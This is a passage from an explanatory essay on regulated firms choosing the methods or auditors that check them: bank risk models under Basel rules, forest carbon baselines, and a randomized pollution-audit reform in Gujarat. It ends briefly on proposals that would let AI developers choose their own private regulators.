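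This evidence does not prove that banks deliberately misreported, and Behn and colleagues do not accuse them of fraud. The researchers inferred interest rates from repayment patterns and firms' accounts, and the same-firm comparison used only 1,677 observations. Rates can also differ because of loan terms or bargaining power. Another possible innocent explanation is that banks could adjust prices freely but had to stick to their approved models, since frequent overrides would attract the supervisor's attention. If so, more discretion should have helped, but under the advanced version, which gives banks more discretion, risk weights tended to be lower and losses higher. Supervisors could not have made the interest-rate comparison themselves because they did not see the rates on individual loans.

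### Three ways to need less capital

A bank can save capital by choosing the more favorable approach. The rules were meant to allow a small saving, to compensate for the cost of building models. For the loans still under the standard approach, switching to the model formula with the reported default estimates would have lowered the average risk weight only from 61.6% to 59.0%. A bank could also propose a model that underestimated default risk for safe firms and overestimated it for risky ones. Such a model could predict the right number of defaults overall and still save capital, because the formula is steepest for safe firms. These offsetting errors can explain only part of the German result, since the approved models' estimates were too low even on average.

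A bank can bias the inputs to its risk model even after a supervisor has approved the model. Some inputs, such as the quality of a firm's management, are matters of judgment, and loan officers can sometimes override the result. Leaving out bad news lowers the default estimate without changing the model.

The third way is to lend more to borrowers whose risk the model underestimates. This can happen without anyone deliberately lowering an estimate. If a firm borrows from whichever bank gives it the lowest default estimate, that estimate will tend to be too low, just as the best of several honest credit ratings tends to be too high. Behn and colleagues found that banks with their own models increased lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to firms with low default estimates. But a bank that won customers because it honestly underestimated their risk would probably charge them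 less, which does not fit the higher interest rates.

The timing of the errors gives some evidence about which of these happened. Estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans came under an approved model, so banks do not seem to have simply rewritten old estimates. But default rates exceeded the estimates by more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The difference was 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Loans under the standard approach showed no such difference. These results fit both shading inputs and moving lending, and the study cannot determine how much each contributed.

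The Map rules in the robot example have the same gap whether or not the robot chooses them, but the gaps in the banks' models seem to have grown after approval, because the estimates then determined how much capital the banks had to hold. A model could therefore have been accurate when a supervisor tested it on older loans and still have failed after it was approved. If supervisors wrote the models themselves, banks could still move their lending toward borrowers whose risk those models underestimated, which is why Behn and colleagues doubt that official models would solve the problem.

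### What an accurate model would save

The case for internal models is that they can distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones. The standard approach requires the same capital for an unsecured loan to a very safe unrated firm as for one to a shaky unrated firm. Using models for regulation also encourages banks to measure risk well. Behn and colleagues calculated how much capital the model formula would have required if banks had entered actual default rates instead of their own estimates. The table shows the capital needed for every €100 of unsecured lending, with the loans divided into four equal groups by estimated default rate.

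| Estimated default rate | Standard approach | Own model, as reported | Own model, actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 8.0 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 8.0 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 8.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 8.0 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

For the safest group, the banks saved €6.10 per €100 compared with the standard approach. Only €1.90 of this could be saved harmlessly, and the other €4.20 came from estimates that were too low. For the riskiest group, the standard approach would have required far too little capital, while the banks' models came close to the right amount.

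Unsecured lending across the four groups totaled about €1,003 billion. The banks needed €45.6 billion of capital for it under their own estimates, but would have needed €80.3 billion based on actual default rates. The standard approach, with a risk weight of 100%, would also have required about €80 billion. By this rough calculation, accurate models would have moved capital from safe loans to risky ones without reducing the total, so the whole €34.7 billion saving came from underestimating risk. Large banks that chose their own models therefore used the less protective approach, as expected under both the weak and the strong form of the question. The calculation leaves out any benefit to borrowers from the extra lending.

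### The output floor

Supervisors first tried to correct the models one by one. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) describes a review by the European Central Bank from 2016 to 2021 that produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it covered. Large differences between banks remained. Some were legitimate, but the Basel Committee had earlier found that banks could disagree widely even about identical loans when it asked 32 of them to assess the same hypothetical portfolio. The differences in measured risk could move a bank's capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction.

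The final Basel III rules, agreed in 2017, restrict which loans banks may model and set minimum values for some estimates. They also add an *output floor*, which limits how much a bank can save by using its own models:

$$\text{risk-weighted assets} = \max(M,\; 0.725\,S)$$

Here $M$ is the total under the approaches that the bank has approval to use, and $S$ is the total under the standard approaches alone. In the Basel Committee's example, $M$ is 76 and $S$ is 140. The floor is 101.5, so the bank needs capital for that amount instead of 76. Lowering its estimates until $M$ fell to 60 would not reduce the capital it needs. A bank with the same $S$ and an $M$ of 110 could still reduce the capital it needs by lowering its estimates until $M$ reached the floor.

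The floor restores only part of the missing capital. If the German loans in the table had belonged to a single bank with no other assets, the floor would have raised its required capital from €45.6 billion to about €58 billion, a little over a third of the way to the €80 billion that actual default rates implied. The floor can also penalize a bank whose loans really are safe. And once the floor determines a bank's required capital, the bank must again hold as much capital against a loan to a safe unrated firm as against a loan to a risky one. This restores the incentive to prefer risky borrowers, which Basel II was supposed to remove.

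### The floor in 2026

The European Union is phasing in the floor, which is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimated that the floor would eventually raise EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 8% on average.

Temporary exceptions weaken the floor until the end of 2032, and possibly until 2036. One exception lets banks use a standard weight of 65% instead of 100% for certain unrated companies if the bank itself estimates their probability of default at 0.5% or less. In the €10 million example, a borrower at 0.54% would not qualify, but one at 0.38% could. A lower estimate can therefore reduce both the model's result and the floor that is supposed to limit it.

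In 2026, the European Commission asked whether to make such exceptions permanent or change the 72.5% level. The European Banking Federation, an industry group, supports extending the exceptions. In *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, Wilkes (2026) reports resistance from Finnish and Dutch supervisors. In *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, Alexander (2026) reports that a senior official at the French regulator argues that reviews and repairs have already dealt with the variation in banks' models. Arnal and Lannoo disagree because substantial variation persisted after the European Central Bank's review.

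The United Kingdom published its final rules in January 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. KPMG's *Basel 3.1* gives 1 January 2030 as the date the floor will be fully in place.

The United States plans to remove most of this choice instead. Its March 2026 proposal would stop the largest banks from using their own models to set capital for credit risk and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud and system failures). Because few models would remain, the proposal has no general output floor. Banks could still use models for trading risk, and Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that the floor would not apply there either. The Federal Reserve's board is due to vote on the final rules on 10 December 2026, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

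## Forest carbon projects choosing among approved methods

A forest carbon project sells credits for the difference between the forest loss it predicts and the loss that occurs. It therefore earns more by predicting heavy deforestation, whereas a bank with its own risk models saves capital by predicting few defaults. For years, the largest certification scheme let project developers choose among several approved prediction methods.

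### Credits and baselines

Each *carbon credit* stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere, and companies buy credits to compensate for their own emissions. Projects that protect tropical forests sell them under the name REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation). The forest loss that a project predicts for a future without it is its *baseline*. Before deductions, the number of credits is

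$$\text{credits} = c\,(B-D)$$

Here $B$ is the baseline in hectares, $D$ is the area people actually cleared, and $c$ is the carbon dioxide that clearing one hectare would release.

Carbon Market Watch's *Error log* (2023), a briefing by a campaign group, gives the example of a 100,000-hectare forest that holds 300 tonnes per hectare. If 1% would disappear each year without the project, the baseline is 1,000 hectares, or 300,000 tonnes. If people clear 800 hectares anyway, the project has saved 200 hectares and should receive 60,000 credits. But if its developer uses a method that predicts a 2% loss, the project receives 360,000 credits, six times as many. The extra 300,000 credits are the coverage gap here, because buyers use them to justify emissions that have not been offset.

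Some methods may predict too little deforestation. With a baseline of 0.9%, this project would earn only 30,000 credits, so switching to a method that predicts 1% would be harmless. But any extra credits earned by predicting more than the true rate represent no real reduction in emissions.

### The four methods

Verra, a nonprofit, runs the Verified Carbon Standard, which had certified 97 REDD+ projects by May 2023. Almost all their credits came from four methods. Each starts from past forest loss in a *reference region*, a larger area that should resemble the project.

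- **VM0006** applies the region's average loss, or its trend, in proportion to the project's area. If it uses a rising trend, it takes the low end of the forecast's 95% confidence interval. It also lowers the predicted rate as forest becomes scarce.
- **VM0007** forecasts the loss for a whole region and then places it on a map of deforestation risk, starting with the riskiest spots. Only the clearing that lands inside the project counts toward the baseline.
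- **VM0009** fits an S-shaped curve to past clearing. Such a curve can rise almost exponentially at first, and the formula can also produce a jump in the year the project starts.
- **VM0015** works much like VM0007 but allows any kind of forecasting model and sets no explicit standard for the model's statistical reliability.

### Seven baselines for each project

West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, compared these methods on the same projects. They computed seven baselines for each of four certified projects, which had each used a different method. One baseline came from VM0009 and two from each of the other methods, with different settings for forest scarcity or different algorithms for drawing the risk map. The table gives the total predicted forest loss from the start of each project to the year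 shown.

| Project | Method its developer used | Recomputed baselines (hectares) | Official baseline (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1112, Brazil, to 2018 | VM0007 | 363 to 8,713 | 4,547 |
| 944, Peru, to 2017 | VM0015 | 3,092 to 77,943 | 26,528 |
| 934, Democratic Republic of Congo, to 2020 | VM0009 | 11,271 to 60,512 | 66,896 |
| 1396, Colombia, to 2020 | VM0006 | 931 to 3,166 | 8,735 |

On average, the highest recomputed baseline was more than 14 times the lowest. The ratio was about 24 in Brazil and 25 in Peru, but only 5 in Congo and 3 in Colombia.

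The mapping algorithm could matter more than the method. For the first five years of the Brazilian project, VM0007 gave a baseline of 320 hectares with one algorithm and 8,713 with the other. In Peru, the algorithm that had given the higher figure in Brazil gave the lower one, 2,843 hectares compared with 11,853. A developer who used VM0009 for all four projects would have had a combined five-year baseline of about 48,300 hectares, the most from any single option. Picking the highest option for each project would have raised the total to about 61,400.

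Both map-based methods require developers to draw several maps and adopt the most accurate, but the accuracy test was weak. The test scores how well a map predicts past clearing, from 0% for no overlap to 100% for a perfect match. Early versions of VM0007 and VM0015 required a minimum score of 40% to 80%, depending on the landscape. Later versions tied the minimum to the amount of recent change in the region, which can be very small. An earlier review of nine projects that had all passed the test found that the best map scored 11.7% and that three scored below 1%.

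### Did developers choose the highest baseline?

All the baselines for one forest predict the same quantity, so if any of them produce empty credits, the highest produces the most. A developer who cared only about credits would always choose the highest baseline, and the answer to the strong form of the question would be yes.

The results for the four projects are mixed. The official baselines in Congo and Colombia exceeded the highest recomputed alternative by 11% and 176%, respectively. The Brazilian baseline was 52% of the highest alternative and the Peruvian one 34%, so those two developers either did not look for the most generous option or could not use it.

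The official figures could exceed the whole recomputed range because developers also made choices within each method, which West and colleagues did not vary. The Congolese project's developers took their figures for past deforestation from a region about 650 kilometres away, which appears to have been more heavily populated and closer to major markets. The researchers used the area around the project instead. In Colombia, the official baseline for the first five years was 6,428 hectares, while the researchers' calculations with the same method gave 840 and 900.

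The data fit the weak form better. Over the first five years, the official baseline was higher than the average of the seven alternatives in all four projects. It was about 4.3 times the average in Colombia, 2.1 in Peru, 1.4 in Congo and 1.07 in Brazil. Over the longer periods in the table, 23 of the 28 alternatives were more conservative than the official baselines.

Four projects are a small sample, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They also used different deforestation data than the developers did, which explains part of the differences. They had to reconstruct the official Congolese baseline from the project's expected credits. Some methods suit only certain landscapes, so a developer could not always choose freely among all four. There is also no direct evidence of intent, and nobody knows whether these developers compared the methods or used one they already knew.

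### What happened to the forests

A high baseline could still be right if the forest was in danger. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, checked this for projects in six countries, including the Peruvian, Congolese and Colombian ones above. For each site, they combined unprotected areas into a comparison forest that had lost trees at a similar rate before the project began. They compared the two forests over the same later years, so that a change in crop prices or government policy would affect both.

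Only 6 of the 26 sites the researchers could evaluate showed evidence of less deforestation than the comparison forest, and the reductions were generally smaller than the projects claimed. They found no such evidence for the Congolese project, whose official baseline was above the entire recomputed range. The table compares average baselines with the researchers' estimates of average reductions, in hectares per year.

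| Projects | Average baseline | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 3,661 | 686 |
| Colombia | 2,550 | 49 |
| Africa | 2,700 | 412 |

Chance alone could explain the Colombian and African reductions. The Peruvian estimate was also uncertain, but a second set of comparison areas gave a larger, statistically significant reduction of 1,269 hectares a year, which is still only about a third of the baseline.

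Eighteen projects had enough published data to convert these results into credits. They were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which about 5.5 million, or 6%, probably represented real reductions. By November 2021, buyers had used 14.6 million credits from these projects.

Satellite records show that the Colombian project's area lost about 640 hectares of forest between 2001 and 2014, while the official baseline predicted ten times that loss in the project's first five years. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference if the developer drew the boundary around forest that was still standing, as many developers did, because such an area will show little past clearing.

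Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) found better results. They estimated that forests in REDD+ projects lost 0.2% of their area a year, compared with 0.4% in similar forests elsewhere. That is a substantial benefit, but much smaller than the projects claimed.

The 2023 study by West and colleagues offers three explanations for the inflated baselines. Developers may have extrapolated alarming trends in good faith. They also fixed their baselines for ten years, so the predictions could become outdated. Or developers may have inflated the baselines to sell more credits. The data are not sufficient to separate these causes.

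### The Berkeley review

The four-project comparison was part of *Quality assessment of REDD+ carbon credit projects*, a larger review by the University of California's Berkeley Carbon Trading Project. Carbon Market Watch, which opposes the use of forest credits as offsets, paid for the research.

The review's director, Haya (2023), in *Comment on Requirements for the development and assessment of Article 6.4 mechanism*, wrote that developers consistently made choices that led to more credits, although the rules told them to be conservative. Auditors, whom the developers hire, did not enforce caution and sometimes did not enforce reasonable compliance either. This is closer to evidence of selection than the four baselines are, because the same tendency appeared in several separate parts of the calculation:

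- Developers' estimates of the carbon in their forests were 23% to 30% higher than the average of the researchers' estimates.
- Projects deducted an average of 4.4% for *leakage*, which is clearing that moves elsewhere when a project protects a forest. According to Carbon Market Watch, the deductions prescribed by the methods range from 10% to 70%.
- Projects understated the risk of losing their trees to natural causes such as fire or pests by a factor of ten.
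- Nearly three quarters of projects reported no external risk, such as political instability.

These errors multiply. In the earlier example, the doubled baseline gave 360,000 credits instead of 60,000. If the developer also overstates the carbon per hectare by 25% and deducts 4.4% for leakage when 20% would be right, the project receives about 430,000 credits instead of 48,000. Neither of the two extra errors looks extreme, but together they raise the total from six times the correct number to nine times.

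Haya argues that almost everyone involved gains from lenient methods. Developers often write the methods themselves, and they earn more when a forest yields more credits. Buyers want cheap credits, so if one method is strict, they turn to cheaper credits from a lenient one. Bond investors have a reason to avoid inflated ratings because their own money is at risk, but a buyer of carbon credits can claim the same climate benefit from a credit that represents no real carbon savings as from a sound one.

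Bad publicity can change this. Bloomberg's *Key Carbon Body Approves New Standards For Nature Offsets* reports that the average price of a REDD+ credit fell from $12.50 in 2022 to $3.60 in 2024, a period in which several studies questioned the projects' effects. But when prices fall across the market, developers with honest baselines are hurt too, much as honest bond issuers are hurt when investors suspect hidden ratings.

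Verra replied that most of the review's findings and recommendations matched changes it had been working on for two years. It said that a single new method for setting baselines would replace the old ones, and that all relevant projects would have to switch by 2025. It had also strengthened its oversight of auditors and introduced new sanctions for poor work. It rejected the demand to count leakage into other countries, arguing that a project in Zambia cannot enforce anything in Zimbabwe. It also noted that many of the researchers had opposed this kind of market for years.

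### California's fixed baseline

In California's program, developers have little control over the baseline but can choose the forest. Most of the program's forest credits go to landowners who promise to manage existing forests to store more carbon. A project receives many of its credits at the start, for the carbon it already holds above a baseline. A lower baseline therefore earns more credits, but the state sets a minimum baseline equal to the average carbon in supposedly similar forests of the region.

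Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets*, found that about 90% of projects used a baseline at this minimum or within 5% of it. The developers of these projects thus chose roughly the most profitable baseline the state allowed. Their choices are much closer to the strong form than those in the four REDD+ projects. Choosing baselines near the minimum also made the regional average the main influence on the number of credits.

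These averages combined very different forests. One region in the Southern Cascades combined ponderosa pine, which stores about 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, with Douglas fir, which stores 122, and tanoak, which stores 192. A tanoak forest could therefore exceed the regional average without a change in management. Almost all the region's projects were in its wettest and most carbon-rich part, where an average forest qualified for credits immediately.

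Badgley and colleagues recalculated the credits of 65 projects by comparing each with forests of similar species. Some projects had received too few credits, but overall about 29% of the 102 million credits were excess (90% confidence interval: 20% to 38%). They stress that this result does not depend on anyone's intentions. Owners of carbon-rich forests had the most to gain from joining, whether or not they noticed the flaw in the averages.

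The German banks could similarly have gained by lending more to borrowers whose risk their models underestimated. A fixed rule does not prevent this kind of selection if the firm can choose where the rule applies.

The 29% measures only the error in the regional averages. It doesn't account for whether the landowners would have cut down their trees without the program, so it is also not comparable with the 94% of expected REDD+ credits that probably represented no reduction. Haya cites two later studies that found little evidence that the projects had changed how owners managed their forests, so the full excess may be much larger.

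### One baseline from an independent party

Verra released its replacement method, VM0048, in November 2023. Independent contractors now estimate future clearing for a whole country, state or province, map the risk and assign each project a share, so developers no longer choose the reference region or make the risk map. The total is fixed, so one developer cannot inflate a baseline independently of the rest of the region. The forecast uses the average of the past ten years, which rules out steeply rising curves, and each baseline lasts six years instead of ten.

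The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an oversight body that awards a quality label, approved the method in November 2024. Carbon Pulse's *Verra operationalises flagship REDD+ methodology in first two jurisdictions* (2025) reports that the first final maps, for two Brazilian states, did not come out until June 2025. By May 2026, according to Verra's *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead*, there were maps for nine jurisdictions: Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, five Brazilian states and the Congolese province of Mai Ndombe. Maps for Tanzania, Kenya and Zambia will take longer because sparse dryland forests are harder to map.

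The new baselines appear to be much lower. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026), a commentary by a firm that rates carbon credits, estimates that 15 established Brazilian projects could issue about 40% fewer credits on average. Almost half of the projects could lose 50% or more of their credits, and a few could issue more than before.

Some developers could still choose between the old rules and the new ones during the changeover. All 97 existing projects must adopt the new rules, VM0048, at their next verification once the maps for their area have been available for six months. A project that requests verification before then may use its old baseline one more time. As of April 2026, five projects in Peru had requested verification, and only three were going to use the new maps. Four projects in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia had also requested it, and probably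 none would use the new maps. Some developers may have wanted to avoid a lower baseline, but Calyx Global notes that some projects could not wait for the maps. Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines and tight liquidity provides further support* reports that the delayed baselines had held up verification and the issue of new credits.

Under VM0048, developers no longer control $B$, but they still select the figures for carbon per hectare and monitor actual clearing in their own projects, so they could inflate $c$ or understate $D$. They can also pick forests that look endangered on the map but are safe for reasons the map omits, such as secure private ownership. This would repeat the problem in California. If deforestation is already falling, a ten-year average will be too high for every project. Haya raised a separate objection, telling Bloomberg that the method did not deserve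 the quality label because it does not ensure that local priorities shape the projects.

West and colleagues would prefer to replace predictions with observations. A project would earn credits according to how much forest similar unprotected areas lost during the same years, and independent analysts would make the comparison. Developers would have no forecast to select, but they would also not know in advance how many credits to expect, which makes a project harder to finance. Good comparison areas may be hard to find or may disappear over time, and someone who wanted more credits could damage the comparison forest.

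## A pollution audit experiment that took the choice away

Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired the auditors who checked them, as developers of forest carbon projects do. In 2009 and 2010, the state's pollution regulator and four economists took the choice of auditor away from about half of the eligible plants in two regions. They picked these plants at random, so the results are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons of bonds, loans and forests.

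### Auditors that plants chose and paid

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat went to court because the state had not stopped factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the nonprofit that helped fund the experiment, says the High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting plants. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had too few staff to inspect every plant itself.

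*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each plant studied could hire any private audit firm that the regulator had certified, at a price the two agreed on. The audit firm visited the plant three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The certified firms are the menu here, and the coverage gap is the share of violations that the chosen firm does not report.

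The system had formal safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. But the regulator did very little to check the auditors' work.

Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, though choosing a cheap auditor is harmless if the auditor is simply efficient.

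Both officials and plant owners were dissatisfied with the audits. According to a Harvard teaching case by the HKS Case Program (2016), officials suspected some auditors but had no proof. Plant owners sued in 2005 to end the program, complaining that the regulator never acted on the reports. The court ruled against them in 2010.

### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of 2010, Duflo and colleagues hired engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants that still chose their own auditors. The auditors had no warning. The legal limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of that limit, but the colleges found 19% in this range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

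The colleges' readings did not cluster just below the limit, as accurate readings would have if plants had cleaned up only as much as they had to, or if a friendly regulator had set a limit that most plants could barely meet. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

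Across all the pollutants, the colleges found 55.7% of readings within the limits. The auditors reported another 28.8% as compliant when they were not.

### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers first split 633 plants at random into two groups, then used the same criteria in both to remove plants that did not need an audit. This left 240 plants under the ordinary system and 233 under a reformed one, which differed in four ways:

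- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

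Auditors under the reform knew about the repeat visits from the start, but the researchers had not specified any penalty for poor work in the first year.

### Fewer false reports

The table shows the percentage of readings within the legal limits in the last audit season of 2010, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| Pollutants | Ordinary system, colleges | Ordinary system, auditors | Reformed system, colleges | Reformed system, auditors |
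|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55.7 | 84.5 | 61.5 | 66.9 |
| Water | 53.8 | 81.1 | 54.6 | 65.3 |
| Air | 58.6 | 89.7 | 73.1 | 69.7 |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance from 28.8% of readings to 5.4%, a drop of 23.4 percentage points (standard error 3.9, 95% confidence interval about 16 to 31). Auditors under the ordinary system reported violations in 15.5% of readings when the true figure was 44.3%, so they caught at most 35% of violations. Under the reform they caught at most 86%.

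Some false reporting continued. For particulates, auditors under the reform still placed 39% of plants just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

Missing reports could have distorted the comparison, since 26% to 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year. When Duflo and colleagues gave more weight to audited plants that resembled those that submitted none, the drop in false reports was 19.0 points, with a standard error of 4.1.

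### Less pollution from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not the plants had submitted reports. Pollutant levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network the four economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction.

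The size of the effect depends partly on a few plants in the ordinary group with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely significant. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are real, because those plants had a record of violations and their other readings were also far above average.

The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and chance could explain the small decrease in air pollution. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size. The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution a good deal without getting below the limit, while the others hardly changed.

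The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant polluting at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. Better auditing therefore could not give a plant slightly over the limit much reason to clean up.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the lower pollution was worth about $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, because the estimate of the damage avoided may not apply to Gujarat and the estimate of costs to plants is incomplete.

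### Separating the choice from the other changes

Plants lost the choice of auditor at the same time as the fee rose and the repeat visits began, so the experiment shows only the effect of the whole package. Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate these effects experimentally because they had too few plants to test each change separately.

The researchers also expected each change to work poorly alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, the deterrent effect of repeat visits would have to outweigh the business that an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency. If they assigned auditors but left the fee at 24,000 rupees, it would not cover the measurements. And without repeat visits, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report.

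Raising the fee probably would not have been enough either. The average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more than skipping it. An auditor that didn't fear losing future work could still earn more by taking the higher fee and inventing the readings.

The study has some evidence on the separate parts of the reform. In 2009, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both systems, and in 2010, 15 of 34 did. The same firm reported compliance 18.0 percentage points less often at plants under the reform than at ordinary plants (standard error 2.2). The difference across all firms was 15.1 points, so the improvement did not come from replacing lenient firms with honest ones. A same-firm comparison that also used the colleges' measurements found a difference in the same direction, but that difference could be due to chance.

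The size of an audit firm's gap therefore depended on who hired the firm and whether anyone checked its work. Similarly, the gaps in German banks' models seem to have grown after approval. Removing the most lenient firms from the certified list would probably not have helped much, because the remaining firms would still have depended on the plants for work.

For the same reason, the experiment does not settle the weak or the strong form of the question. Both forms compare the chosen option with the others on the menu under the same conditions, but the randomly assigned auditors worked under different conditions from the chosen ones. Duflo and colleagues also mention a companion study with some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Some plants may therefore have preferred accurate auditors, which hints that the strong form fails.

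At the start of 2009, a year before the bonus for accuracy began, auditors under the reform reported pollution 0.22 standard deviations higher than ordinary auditors did, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. When the bonus began in 2010, the difference grew by another 0.26 standard deviations (standard error 0.09). Plants had lost their choice of auditor a year earlier, so that loss cannot explain the increase. But something else could have changed at the same time, such as the mix of audit firms taking part.

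Repeat visits may also have made audits more accurate at plants that still chose their auditors. After the colleges began checking ordinary plants in late 2010, audit firms became more accurate at those plants if one of their clients had recently been checked. This evidence, which Duflo and colleagues call tentative, suggests that a regulator could reduce false reporting somewhat by checking auditors' work, even if plants still chose and paid them. The study does not isolate the effect of taking away the choice while leaving the fee and the checks unchanged.

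The results also cover only two years. Over a longer period, plants might find ways to influence assigned auditors, or the colleges might start colluding with the auditors they check.

### What Gujarat kept

In 2012, the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat measurements by academic auditors. They needed the High Court's permission because the court had created the audit system, and they did not get it until 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors across the state, so neither the auditors nor the officials can decide who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed price for their audits, which makes it harder to reward an auditor for a favorable report.

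J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said the new guidelines also required checks on the auditors' accuracy. But 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggested that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have delayed the checks.

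Gujarat therefore took away the plants' choice of auditor but did not adopt the on-site checks that made false reports risky. An auditor no longer needs to please a plant to be hired again, but it could still make up readings to save money or accept a secret payment. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures for false reporting since 2015, so it is unclear how much of the improvement lasted.

### Attempts to copy the reform

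Pollution regulators in two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the reform but did not adopt them. Neither state had a system of outside auditors to build on, and a new one would have been open to legal challenge. As of 2019, their rules required firms only to certify their own compliance once a year. India's national clean air program encouraged states to follow Gujarat, and the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the study in guidance on independent verification.

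In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the national Environment Audit Rules. The rules require auditors to be assigned to projects at random and forbid them from having a financial interest in the projects they audit. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails.

The rules leave the size of the audit fee and how it is paid to later guidelines. They also include audits assigned by a project's own developer in the auditors' duties, which fits poorly with random assignment and might let some firms keep choosing their auditors. Policy Circle's commentary *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the text alone will not decide whether the rules work, and that much depends on the auditors' capacity and independence, on enforcement and on funding.

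At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting the agency that would certify and monitor the auditors. In June 2026, the environment minister said the government had developed a complete process and rules for the audits (*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*, 2026).

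## AI developers choosing their own regulators and auditors

A well-known proposal for regulating AI would let each developer choose its own regulator. Six large AI companies are already choosing outside auditors under a voluntary agreement with the US government. Gujarat, by contrast, now assigns auditors to its factories at random.

### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed a market with three kinds of participant:

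- *Governments* decide what results regulation has to achieve, license private regulators and oversee them.
- *Private regulators*, which may be companies or nonprofits, work out how to achieve those results and compete for clients.
- *Targets* are the organizations that build or use AI. Each of them must buy regulation from a licensed regulator.

One example is commercial drones that an attacker could fool with manipulated images. A government might set a maximum number of crashes per million flights. One licensed private regulator might require tests against manipulated images, while another might monitor flights and ground any drone that behaves oddly. The drone company chooses between these regulators, and so chooses which set of rules it must follow.

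The main argument for this arrangement is that regulating AI requires the same scarce talent as building it. Clark and Hadfield note that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. A market for regulation could draw private money into inventing better ways to regulate. Private regulators could also revise their rules faster than a legislature and work across borders. Competition could also produce harmless permissiveness, in which a regulator wins clients by finding a cheaper way to meet the government's target without allowing more harm.

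A regulator can also win clients by being lenient, as rating agencies can. Clark and Hadfield, who both held positions at OpenAI at the time, treat the rating agencies' part in the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings. They are more encouraged by private certification of medical devices and by the approved regulators of British lawyers. To counter the danger of leniency, they propose that the government police results, with the power to withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients miss the target. Unlike in industry self-regulation, the companies would never decide what counts as safe enough.

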